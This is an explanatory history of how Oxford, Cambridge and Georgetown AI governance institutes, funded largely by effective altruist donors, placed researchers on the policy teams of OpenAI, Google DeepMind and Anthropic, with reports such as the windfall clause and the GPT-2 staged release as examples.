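# How AI governance research institutes have supplied staff to the policy teams of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

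## The research institutes, the labs' policy teams and who paid for them

AI governance is the set of norms, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The term also covers research on these, which few people did for a living in the mid-2010s. Much of the early research came from university centres in Oxford and Cambridge, and a larger centre opened in Washington in 2019. Donors from the effective altruism movement paid for a good part of this work.

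Since about 2016, researchers from these centres have taken jobs at three frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The three are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, lists all three among the places its alumni have gone. Some people have worked for an institute, a lab and a government. Jade Leung, for example, helped to found and lead GovAI and then worked for OpenAI. By August 2025, according to the staff list in GovAI's *Team*, she was chief technology officer of the British government's AI safety institute, which tests the labs' models.

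### Four institutes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding. It closed in April 2024 after a long quarrel with the university's Philosophy Faculty. Its researchers began with the ethics of human enhancement and moved on to existential risk, meaning the ways humanity might die out early or lose its long-term potential. AI became a main topic in about 2011. The AI chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on catastrophic risks grew into the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, reports in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years and around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic.

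FHI's work on governance started from a worry about races to build powerful AI. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several competing teams, each able to go faster by taking less care. In the model, the teams have a reason to do so if the winner takes everything. A technical fix for AI safety would not remove that incentive, which is roughly why FHI wanted political scientists as well as computer scientists. The political scientist Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, which grew into FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021 as GovAI.

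GovAI's researchers concentrate on the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security. They study how developers should decide what to build and release, how governments can regulate developers, and what international coordination could add. They also work on "compute governance", the use of access to chips and data centres to influence who can train large models. GovAI's August 2025 staff list has 38 names, including administrators.

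Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) covers a wider subject and has weaker links to the labs. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who later became an early investor in Anthropic, founded it in 2012. CSER's *About us* lists biological, environmental and AI risks as its topics, along with general methods for managing extreme technological risk. The first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015. The full-time team grew to 14, and CSER listed 18 full-time staff in January 2025, several of them administrators. Some of Cambridge's AI work takes place at the related Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which CSER launched in 2016 with £10m to spend over ten years.

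The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, opened in January 2019 with a $55m grant. Georgetown announced it under the title *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and he hired from the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. CSET's analysts study what AI and other new technologies mean for national security, with much of their attention on China. By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Its announcement that year listed the National Security Council, the White House science office, Congress and Stanford as places where former staff had gone, but no AI companies. Such announcements highlight the best placements, so the list proves little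 about where everyone went, but it does suggest that CSET was mainly training people for government.

These four institutes have always been closely connected. Matheny is an FHI alumnus. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was FHI's administrator before he became CSER's founding executive director, and he now sits on GovAI's board, as does Toby Ord, who was a senior researcher at FHI for many years. Dafoe is listed as a CSER research affiliate. Helen Toner was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which provided most of this money, and then studied the Chinese AI industry from Beijing as an affiliate of the Oxford centre. She next joined the founding team of CSET, which Open Philanthropy had just funded. She now runs CSET and is also on GovAI's board. A lab that hired from any of the institutes was hiring from a small circle of people who mostly knew each other.

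### Effective altruism and its donors

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out which ways of doing good achieve the most, and then put money and careers behind them. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history by the journalist Ough, describes Ord as one of the movement's key founders. He co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to charities they judge effective. Global poverty and health were the obvious places to start, and the argument for moving from there to AI is about scale. If future people count as much as living ones, a catastrophe that ended civilisation would prevent every life that might have followed, so even a small cut in its probability is worth a great deal, and more so if hardly anyone else is working on it. An effective altruist who accepts this may choose an AI policy institute over a malaria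 charity, but someone who gives less weight to future people, or who distrusts probabilities that nobody can check, will not.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, accepted enough of the argument to become the largest donor in the field. Most of its money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Georgetown University*, Open Philanthropy's note explaining the CSET grant, argued that demands for government action on AI would grow with the technology, and that the quality of the advice officials received would then matter a lot. It argued that a foundation, being outside universities, industry and government, was well placed to pay for that advice. It also said that many national security officials equated technological superiority with safety, which could make accidents and arms races more likely.

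The same note called the risks and benefits of advanced AI "speculative and poorly understood" and said the grant might be premature. It also raised the concern that CSET could do harm by drawing attention to AI and bringing on regulation too early. In 2019 the main funder of AI governance research was itself wary of early regulation, which is useful context for the labs' positions.

GovAI drew on the same donors at a smaller scale. By July 2022, it had received nearly $3m from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. CSER had received a little over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June of that year, according to the forum's *Centre for the Study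 of Existential Risk*.

### How FHI's funding changed

The effect of this money is clearest at FHI, because the institute had operated without it for more than a decade. Most of the figures below are Sandberg's.

| Years | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin 21st Century School, Oxford | £1.3m |
| 2012–2014 | The same school, for work on future technology | £1.2m |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9m |
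| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, to FHI researchers | $1.8m |
| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2m |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | up to £13.3m |

Sandberg estimates that the Martin School supplied 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016, with Amlin and private donors supplying 20% each. Those shares seem to leave out the European and Future of Life Institute grants. The early funding came with conditions. Researchers wrote papers on less important topics to cover costs, and Amlin's grant funded a study of systemic risk in insurance, which Sandberg calls useful but not a natural fit.

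In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) £1,620,452, of which £1m went into reserves that had stood at about £327,000. FHI was spending about £1m a year, mostly from academic grants that arrived at irregular intervals, and it explained at the time that the larger reserves let it hire without waiting for the next block grant. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) sets out the case for the grant. In it, the programme officer Nick Beckstead praised Bostrom's originality and found the researchers' values "aligned with effective altruism". The reservations included FHI's "relatively limited experience with policy analysis and advocacy". Beckstead also counted FHI's technical collaboration with DeepMind as a strength, since DeepMind was one of the leading AI developers, and the questions for follow-up included how the collaborations with industrial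 labs were going. So the donor wanted the institute close to the labs well before many of its governance researchers went to work in them.

Beckstead already had ties to the Future of Humanity Institute, and the list of key papers it left when it closed includes one of his from 2015. He investigated the 2018 award as well, which was far larger. Open Philanthropy's note on that award, *Future of Humanity Institute*, gives a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years, slightly above the £13.3m that Oxford announced. That is about £4.5m a year, for an institute that had recently run on £1m a year. The largest parts were for a training programme for young researchers, biosecurity, and the Governance of AI Program. The University of Oxford's announcement, *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*, called it the largest donation in the Philosophy Faculty's history.

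FHI got less from the grant than the headline figure suggests. Only £6m came up front, and the rest depended on hiring. The Faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze it, and Sandberg writes that a large part of the grant remained unspent. Both of the main histories of FHI come from sympathetic sources. Sandberg worked there almost from the start and warns that his account is not unbiased, and the magazine that published Ough's article takes money from Open Philanthropy, as the article discloses.

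### Three kinds of lab team

People often say that a researcher "went to do policy" at a lab, which can mean at least three different jobs.

A public policy team represents the lab to legislators and governments. Its members read draft bills, talk to the staff of the committees handling them, edit the company's replies to government consultations, and prepare executives for hearings. The work resembles government affairs at any large company. The team produces the lab's public positions on laws, and the people who do this work well tend to have worked in politics or the civil service.

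A policy research team studies how advanced AI should be governed and advises the lab's leaders. Its members do much the same work as institute researchers. They read, draft papers (often with outside academics) and debate questions such as what an independent audit of a lab would have to check. They also write confidential memos on whether to publish a result or what to commit to before a competitor does, and the leaders decide whether to act on them.

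A frontier-risk team tests models for dangerous capabilities and sets safeguards by comparing the results with the lab's frontier safety framework, the published policy that ties safeguards to capabilities. A team member might watch a new model try to break into a practice computer network, or work with a biologist to judge whether the model's answers would help someone make a weapon. This job affects products most directly, because a bad result can delay a release.

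The boundaries between these jobs blur, and labs reorganise often. Dafoe's title at Google DeepMind, Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, covers both frontier risk and policy research. Still, the institutes seem to prepare people better for policy research than for lobbying. GovAI's research questions are close to those of a policy research team, while Beckstead's remark about advocacy suggests that FHI prepared people poorly for lobbying. GovAI's list of affiliates fits this pattern. Four people on it, Dafoe and three research scientists, held posts at Google DeepMind in August 2025, and none had a public policy title. This is thin evidence, since it covers four people at one company and the list includes only alumni who stayed in touch.

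The kind of team researchers join determines where any influence should show up. On a public policy team, they could change what a lab tells legislators. On a policy research team, they could shape the lab's papers and private advice without changing its lobbying. On a frontier-risk team, they could alter the tests a model has to pass.

### Movement and agreement

The question is who moved, into which jobs, and what changed at the labs as a result. The last part is hard to answer. If a lab hires a researcher who has argued for outside testing of AI models and endorses such testing a year later, the researcher may have persuaded the leadership. Or the lab may have hired someone who already agreed with it, or changed its position for other reasons, such as government pressure. Influence can also run the other way, if researchers who hope for a job at a lab, or whose friends work there, limit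 their proposals to what the lab will accept.

Some of the labs' founders knew these ideas before they hired anyone from the institutes. Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011, when DeepMind was newly founded. Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, wrote while running Y Combinator that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the best thing he had seen on AI risk. A lab whose founder had already read Bostrom might have taken up some of the institutes' proposals without hiring any of their researchers. A position that a lab adopts after a researcher arrives, and keeps when it becomes expensive, is better evidence of the researcher's influence than one the lab already held or dropped when it became expensive.

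## 2016–2020: From an Oxford research programme to OpenAI's policy team

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hired Miles Brundage as a policy research fellow in 2016. He was a doctoral student at Arizona State University, where he studied the social side of science and technology. FHI announced that he would organise a workshop on AI policy early in 2017. He was also working with Bostrom on "early commitment mechanisms for AI developers", roughly, promises that labs could make before much depended on them. In the same notice, FHI introduced Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher working on a joint project of FHI, OpenAI and DeepMind. FHI's technical staff were therefore collaborating with two of the three labs before any of its governance researchers left for one. By 2018 Brundage was working for OpenAI.

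### The Oxford workshop

Brundage and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired the workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), lists 36 participants. Two, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, worked for OpenAI. Three worked for DeepMind, including Leike, who kept his FHI affiliation. Toner came from Open Philanthropy, and Amanda Askell and Michael Page from the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. Under Chatham House rules, participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it.

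On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and small groups then worked through possible attacks and defences. A smaller group met on the second day, agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and voted on which defences looked useful and feasible. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) announced that the organisers would turn the results into that agenda, which grew into a 100-page report published a year later. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions. Seven listed FHI as an employer, four listed CSER, three listed OpenAI (Clark, Amodei and Page, who had changed jobs since the workshop) and none listed DeepMind.

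*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more targets. One example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors an email to one victim. AI could do the research and writing that limit how many such emails a person can send. The paper also predicted new kinds of attack, such as imitating someone's voice, and attacks that would be harder to trace. It made four general recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, AI researchers should consider misuse when choosing what to work on, the field should borrow good practice from computer security, and a wider range of people should join the discussion.

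The report's discussion of openness concerned the labs most directly. Machine learning researchers at the time published most of what they found, often with the code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some results. They suggested studying risk assessments before publication, arrangements for sharing sensitive work only with trusted groups, and "central access", in which customers use a system through its owner's service without receiving the system itself. They presented these ideas as questions. They also warned that companies might cite misuse when they really wanted to protect a commercial advantage, and asked anyone who held work back to explain why in public.

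*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) barely discusses FHI's original worry about races between developers. It calls a "race to the bottom" on safety a real and urgent threat but places it outside the report's scope, along with mass unemployment. This probably made the report easier for lab employees to sign. It attributes the dangers mostly to criminals, hostile states and authoritarian governments, and presents the labs as able to help.

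### Dafoe's programme

Dafoe launched the Governance of AI Program at FHI in the same year as the workshop. Sandberg writes that with the programme and Dafoe's first research agenda the field had "a name, a plan, and a home". In an interview published in May 2018, Dafoe counted almost a dozen people in the group (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*). The interview was for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice.

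Dafoe's agenda had three parts. The "technical landscape" covered trends in AI and how hard it would be to make advanced systems safe. "AI politics" covered what companies, governments and the public would do if each pursued its own interests. "AI governance" covered what institutions people should build if they managed to cooperate. Labs matter to all three because their staff know the technology, and because the labs compete with one another and would have to follow any agreement.

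Dafoe thought his field was where AI safety research had been two years earlier. He had just had lunch at an effective altruism conference in London with a table full of talented people looking for a way to contribute, and he told Wiblin that "we're struggling with building a career pipeline". His colleague Carrick Flynn had written a guide to careers in AI policy and strategy, but the Oxford group had about a dozen people, so most readers of such advice would have to find work elsewhere.

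### The first moves to OpenAI

Brundage was on OpenAI's policy team by November 2018, when the former New York Times journalist Smith (2018) released an interview recorded while Brundage was still at Oxford. He remained an associate at FHI. His website lists three jobs at OpenAI: research scientist on the policy team, head of policy research, and senior adviser on its readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for systems about as capable as people across most kinds of work). He does not date the promotions, but according to the online profile *Miles Brundage*, he became head of policy research in January 2021. Fortune (2024) reported that he resigned in October 2024, after more than six years at OpenAI.

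Cullen O'Keefe spent the summer of 2018 as an intern at Dafoe's centre, graduated from Harvard Law School in May 2019 and joined OpenAI's policy team that August. He led two effective altruism groups while at Harvard. In a January 2020 EA Forum post inviting questions, he described himself as both an OpenAI research scientist and an affiliate of the Oxford centre. According to Lawfare's *Cullen O'Keefe*, he held policy and legal posts at OpenAI for four and a half years. He now directs research at the Institute for Law & AI and is still a GovAI affiliate.

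It would be a stretch to say that FHI supplied Girish Sastry to OpenAI, because his link to the institute is a co-written paper, a much looser tie than a job there. He wrote the 2017 paper, on training AI systems safely under human supervision, with Owain Evans of FHI and two others, and Sandberg lists it among the institute's research. Sastry was at OpenAI by April 2020. MATS's *Girish Sastry*, a biography from a training programme for AI safety researchers, places him on OpenAI's policy research team, where he worked on forecasting, compute governance and security policy.

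Askell, who attended the 2017 workshop while at the Centre for Effective Altruism, was also at OpenAI by April 2020. Brundage, O'Keefe and Sastry all did policy research, so the main change for them was a new employer, which gave them the chance to see unreleased models.

### Holding back GPT-2

The release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early test for OpenAI's policy researchers. The language model could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose, and in February OpenAI announced that it would hold back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), about a twelfth of the full number. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI staff looked for signs of misuse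 and worked with outside researchers who studied how convincing the text was.

This was close to an approach that the 2018 report had suggested studying, which involved assessing the risk before publishing, delaying where necessary and explaining the decision in public. The two are directly connected, because Amodei, Clark and Brundage co-wrote both the report and the GPT-2 announcement. It is harder to say that the idea travelled from Oxford to OpenAI, because Amodei and Clark already worked for OpenAI when they attended the workshop. In April 2018, before Brundage arrived, OpenAI had also published a Charter, its statement of principles, which predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. OpenAI might well have delayed GPT-2 without hiring anybody from FHI.

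Many machine learning researchers disliked the decision. Some thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others objected that academics could not study the model without access to it. In August, two researchers from Brown University released their own full-size copy, which limited what any further delay could achieve. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. That could mean that the staged release had worked, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The episode showed that OpenAI would delay a release on policy grounds, though the delay cost it little because GPT-2 was not a commercial product.

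From June 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an online service and kept the model itself, which is the "central access" arrangement from the 2018 report. I would not credit the policy researchers with this decision. Brundage and colleagues had taken the arrangement from companies that already sold image recognition this way, and OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason not to give the model away.

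### The windfall clause

While at OpenAI, O'Keefe published the best-known proposal from Dafoe's centre on what labs should do with their money. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate a large part of any extreme profits, meaning profits that no firm could earn without a breakthrough that transformed the economy. All six authors, including Leung and Dafoe, listed themselves as members of the Oxford centre, and O'Keefe gave an OpenAI email address.

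The authors hoped the money would help people who lost their jobs to automation and keep the gains from going only to shareholders. They also thought financially secure people would be less likely to back drastic political responses. A promise is easier to obtain early, when a company does not yet expect such profits and gives up little by signing.

The amount due works like an income tax, except that the brackets depend on the size of the world economy. A firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It owes 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world product, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm that earns $5tn in 2060, when they expect world product to be $268tn (both in 2010 dollars). Its profits are about 1.9% of world product, and it owes the following.

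| Slice of the firm's profit | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| First $268bn | 0% | $0 |
| Next $2,412bn | 1% | $24.12bn |
| Remaining $2,320bn | 20% | $464bn |
| Whole $5,000bn | 9.8% on average | $488.12bn |

A bill of $488bn a year looks impossible for a board to approve, so *The Windfall Clause* estimates what the promise would cost a firm in 2019. It assumes a 1% chance that the firm reaches such profits and then owes the same sum every year for ever. Discounted at about 10% a year, the present cost is $64.9bn if the profits arrive, which gives an expected cost of $649m. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave that year. The calculation seems to use a rate nearer 11%. At exactly 10% the expected cost is about $1bn, which does not change the argument much. The 1% chance matters more, because the expected cost rises in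 proportion to it. If a lab put its chance of such profits at one in ten, the expected cost would be about $6.5bn, so the firms most likely to owe the money have the most reason to refuse.

The legal argument depends on the same calculation. American courts generally let managers give away company money if, given what they knew at the time, they could reasonably think it served the company. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay for the head of a small company, although he later made more than $5bn from them.

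*The Windfall Clause* addresses two objections. The first is that governments should simply tax windfall profits. The paper replies that taxation might be better overall, but that a clause needs only the firm's consent and could send money across borders. It concedes more to the second objection, that firms would escape through loopholes or simply refuse to comply. Careful drafting would help, it argues, but the clause probably cannot stop a firm that is determined to break its word. The paper also leaves open who would distribute the money.

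OpenAI had already made similar promises. In its 2018 Charter, it promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, but gave no figures. In March 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a non-profit, set up a company that could take investment and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

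The cap was stricter than the clause in some ways. Investors got nothing above their limit, while the clause never takes more than half of an extra dollar of profit. The cap could also take effect sooner, since investors with a combined $1bn stake would reach it after receiving $100bn in total, over however many years. Gross world product in 2019 was about $88tn, so under the clause a firm would have owed nothing until it made $88bn in a single year, and only 1% on further profits up to about $880bn. But OpenAI's surplus went to its own non-profit parent, while O'Keefe and colleagues wanted distributors whom the public would accept as accountable and legitimate.

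The windfall clause did not produce OpenAI's profit cap, which the company announced five months before O'Keefe joined and nine months before his paper appeared. The two ideas more likely had a common source. Bostrom had suggested a windfall clause in *Superintelligence*, which Altman admired, and in 2016 he and Brundage were thinking about early commitments by developers. When OpenAI published the Charter, it acknowledged feedback from people outside the company without naming them, so advice from Oxford is possible but undocumented. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025.

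### *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*

Brundage organised his next large report while working at OpenAI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) grew out of an April 2019 workshop and examined how outsiders could check AI developers' claims about their systems. It had 59 authors, ten of whom worked for OpenAI, including O'Keefe, Sastry, Askell and Clark. Five, including Leung and Dafoe, listed FHI as an affiliation, four listed CSET and three listed CSER. Ten of the 59 had also co-written the 2018 report, some of them while working for a different employer. Toner and Flynn were now at CSET, and Brundage had moved from Oxford to OpenAI.

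Because companies had published many ethical principles that nobody could enforce, Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", falsifiable statements that people could test against evidence. For example, a user might want to check that a translation service kept documents private, or a developer might want to know that its competitors were not cutting corners. The second case involves the race between developers, which the 2018 report had set aside. If each team could see that the others were taking care, it would have less reason to take risks.

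The authors made ten recommendations and divided them among several groups:

- AI developers should run red-team exercises, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, and share their methods. They should also try paying outsiders who find bias or safety flaws, report more of the incidents in which their systems go wrong, and build better tools for protecting private data.
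- One or more labs should measure in detail how much computing power a single project uses.
- A coalition of interested parties should set up a task force on how to carry out and pay for third-party audits, meaning checks by people outside the lab.
- Standards bodies should work out what records developers must keep for safety-critical systems, and industry and academia should work together on secure chips.
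- Developers and funders should support research on interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs.
- Governments should pay for much more computing power for academics, who otherwise cannot test what companies claim.

These requests were easy for the labs to accept. On audits, the most intrusive idea, "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" asked only for a group to study the options. It also acknowledged that checking claims would not be enough and that governments and standards bodies would have to give developers the right incentives. The ten OpenAI names on the report did not commit OpenAI to anything, since the report stated that being listed did not mean endorsing all of it.

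Red teaming is the best-documented case of an idea moving from these reports into OpenAI's practice. Brundage and colleagues recommended it in 2018 and again in 2020. According to the Institute for Progress' *Miles Brundage*, the team he managed at OpenAI then developed its programme of red teaming by outside experts. This link through one person is much stronger evidence of influence than a similarity between two documents. However, the biography comes from a think tank where he is a fellow, and red teaming was already common in computer security, so someone else might have introduced it at OpenAI.

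Third-party audits, the first recommendation of the 2020 report, took much longer. Brundage is still working on them from outside OpenAI, as head of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The non-profit works to make audits of frontier AI "effective and universal", according to CNAS's *Dr. Miles Brundage*.

### Dafoe's theory of impact

By September 2020, several colleagues and collaborators of the Oxford centre had gone to OpenAI. In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, Dafoe (2020) set out a view of research in which such moves count as a success. He wrote the essay mainly for longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the distant future.

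He begins with what he calls an asset-decision model. At some point somebody makes a decision that matters, perhaps an AI researcher, a chief executive, a general or a head of state. Earlier research supplies assets that help that person decide well. An asset can be a technical solution, a strategic insight, a shared sense of the risks, a competent adviser with good motives, or the reputation and contacts that get the adviser a hearing.

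Dafoe then contrasts two models of where the value of research comes from. On the "product model", nearly all of it lies in what researchers write down, and a funder pays for answers to particular questions. This suits vaccine research, where everyone knows in advance what a useful result would look like. Dafoe thinks researchers lean towards this model partly because grant applications and academic careers reward it. On his "field-building model", most of the value of research comes from its effects on the people who do it and the community around them. They learn the subject, gain authority and meet each other, and senior people can spot good juniors, train them, vouch for them and place them in jobs. He guesses that about 80% of the value of AI governance research is of this kind. He thinks the written product accounts for a larger share of the value in technical AI safety than in governance,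 but still less than half.

Dafoe's main argument for this comes from the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the need for global control, but nobody could have drafted a workable treaty that early. The outcome in 1945 and 1946 depended on Soviet and American suspicion, technical details, and personalities. The most serious American plan needed the technical ability of people like the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves nearly blocked it, and in Dafoe's view the financier Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that a detailed plan for controlling AI, written many years ahead, is almost certain to fail, but that writing one prepares people to act when the time comes. They will also need "trusted access to those who have power", or the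 preparation is wasted.

An institute that loses a good researcher to OpenAI loses the papers that person would have written, and on the product model that is simply a loss. On the field-building model, the institute has also put an adviser close to decisions that may turn out to matter, which is a large part of its purpose. Dafoe does not name the labs as a destination when he writes about placing junior researchers, and many of his examples would apply equally well to government. The case for labs is strongest for readers who expect one group to build a system far more capable than humans, perhaps quite suddenly. For them, he writes, the priority is to help the groups most likely to do so have the best culture, organisation and safety expertise. Dafoe thought this scenario important but wanted people to prepare for others too, such as a slow spread of ordinary AI that unsettles economies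 and military deterrence. In those cases many more people would make the important decisions, most of them outside the labs.

The 80% is Dafoe's personal estimate, and it would be hard to test. His evidence is partly that he had learned a great deal about international control that he could not easily put on paper. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check an adviser's judgement or a private memo for mistakes as they can a published paper. A placement also achieves nothing unless the adviser is right and somebody listens, so a count of placements measures the assets but not the decisions. Dafoe still thought institutes should usually judge people by their research, much as governments award grants on scientific merit while hoping for wider benefits, and he expected written answers to matter more as particular problems became urgent.

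The essay came too late to explain why Brundage or O'Keefe went to OpenAI, though Dafoe's remark about a career pipeline shows that he already had placement in mind in 2018. The essay better fits the move of Jade Leung, the Oxford centre's head of research and partnerships. Her doctorate, finished in 2019, examined how governments and companies had struggled over earlier technologies, and the University of Oxford's *Showing articles associated with Jade Leung* lists the role of private firms in governing AI as her special interest. She left the centre in 2020, according to the trade publication BusinessCloud, and joined OpenAI in 2021, according to AI Speakers Agency's *Jade Leung Speaker Spotlight*. She started there as an adviser on governance and policy and became governance lead before moving to the British government.

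## 2021–2022: GovAI's founder joins DeepMind and the centre leaves Oxford

The year after he published his essay on the value of trusted advisers, Dafoe went to work for DeepMind. GovAI, which he had founded and directed, left the University of Oxford at about the same time. Former FHI staff tend to attribute the centre's exit to FHI's long quarrel with the Philosophy Faculty, but GovAI cited Dafoe's new job when it announced the move. Depending on which mattered more, either Oxford pushed its governance researchers out or DeepMind changed the centre's standing by hiring its director.

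### The freeze on hiring at FHI

Sandberg writes that the Faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020. Ough dates the freeze to late that year and adds that FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions. The freeze came at a bad time for the governance researchers, who needed to recruit from outside philosophy. Even without a freeze, according to Sandberg, FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior staff whose discipline belonged to another faculty.

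Routine business was also slow. FHI's staff had a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic, a donor offered money to extend FHI's Covid-19 forecasts to the whole world. Ough reports that the project never happened, partly because the money would have paid for software engineers from outside the university.

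These accounts come from FHI's side. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the university intended the restrictions to throttle their work. Neither history includes the Faculty's version. The chair of the Faculty declined to speak to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with the statement it had already issued about FHI's closure.

Some of the university's complaints have become public anyway, through former FHI staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote on the EA Forum that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email, travelled without filling in risk assessments and left the Faculty paying for a guest's SIM card. FHI and the Faculty also disagreed more fundamentally about the purpose of research. A former assistant director of FHI told Ough that the Faculty valued peer-reviewed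 papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI had also grown larger than the Faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers.

Sandberg accepts that FHI was partly to blame. He writes that it put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how other parts of the university would receive several of its messages, and managed its growth badly. These admissions carry more weight than the complaints because he had reason to defend the institute. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, made a similar point when he resigned in August 2021. He told Bostrom that, as director, Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university, and that the institute had suffered for it. The Faculty's rules alone seem unlikely to explain FHI's closure, since the Faculty also housed the Global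 Priorities Institute, which studied comparably large questions in a more conventional academic style and survived.

### Why GovAI left the university

GovAI explained on the EA Forum that DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role and that the university had told the centre he could not hold both appointments. GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on him holding both, so it chose to become an independent non-profit. The EA Forum's reference entry dates the change to June 2021.

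In a history written three years later, Sandberg gives a different motive, writing that the governance team left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the Faculty's administration had imposed. GovAI had treated administration as background, saying that it had already considered setting up a non-profit, partly because the overheads would be much lower, and that most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks anyway.

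GovAI's announcement did not mention the freeze, but that is weak evidence that the freeze was unimportant. Five FHI people whom GovAI wanted in the new organisation still needed the university's approval to take part, and a public complaint would not have helped them get it. The same caution applies to GovAI's annual report for 2020, in which Dafoe praised Oxford as "a rich intellectual environment" and looked forward to finding new researchers.

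The two explanations fit together fairly well. The job offer explains the timing, since GovAI would otherwise have had no need to choose in mid-2021. The freeze made the choice easier. GovAI could presumably have asked Oxford to accept another director and kept the university's name, but it would have given up much of its ability to grow.

Leaving Oxford took several months of work. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an established charity, became GovAI's fiscal sponsor, lending it legal status and handling its money. GovAI reported raising $3.8m in 2021 and thanked Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and three other donors. Ben Garfinkel, who had worked with Dafoe since the group's early days at Yale, took over as acting director. He wrote that the exit had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and starting programmes. FHI had lost roughly the same flexibility under the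 freeze. GovAI relaunched around the turn of 2022 with a core team of ten, including Dafoe, and by late 2026 it listed about 60 staff.

GovAI kept some ties to Oxford. It worked from the same building as FHI, and at the relaunch Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team, according to GovAI. GovAI did not give Oxford's reasons for objecting to Dafoe's outside post, but the university evidently allowed some such posts, so it may have objected to the company or the seniority of the role.

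### FHI's last years

FHI kept shrinking after its largest team left. Sandberg blames the freeze for the loss of its lead researchers and many of its junior ones, and by June 2022 the institute had as few staff as in 2017. In January 2023 Bostrom published a 1996 email in which he had made racist remarks, along with an apology, because a critic had found it and was about to release it. The university suspended him while it investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist. According to FHI's closing statement, the Faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

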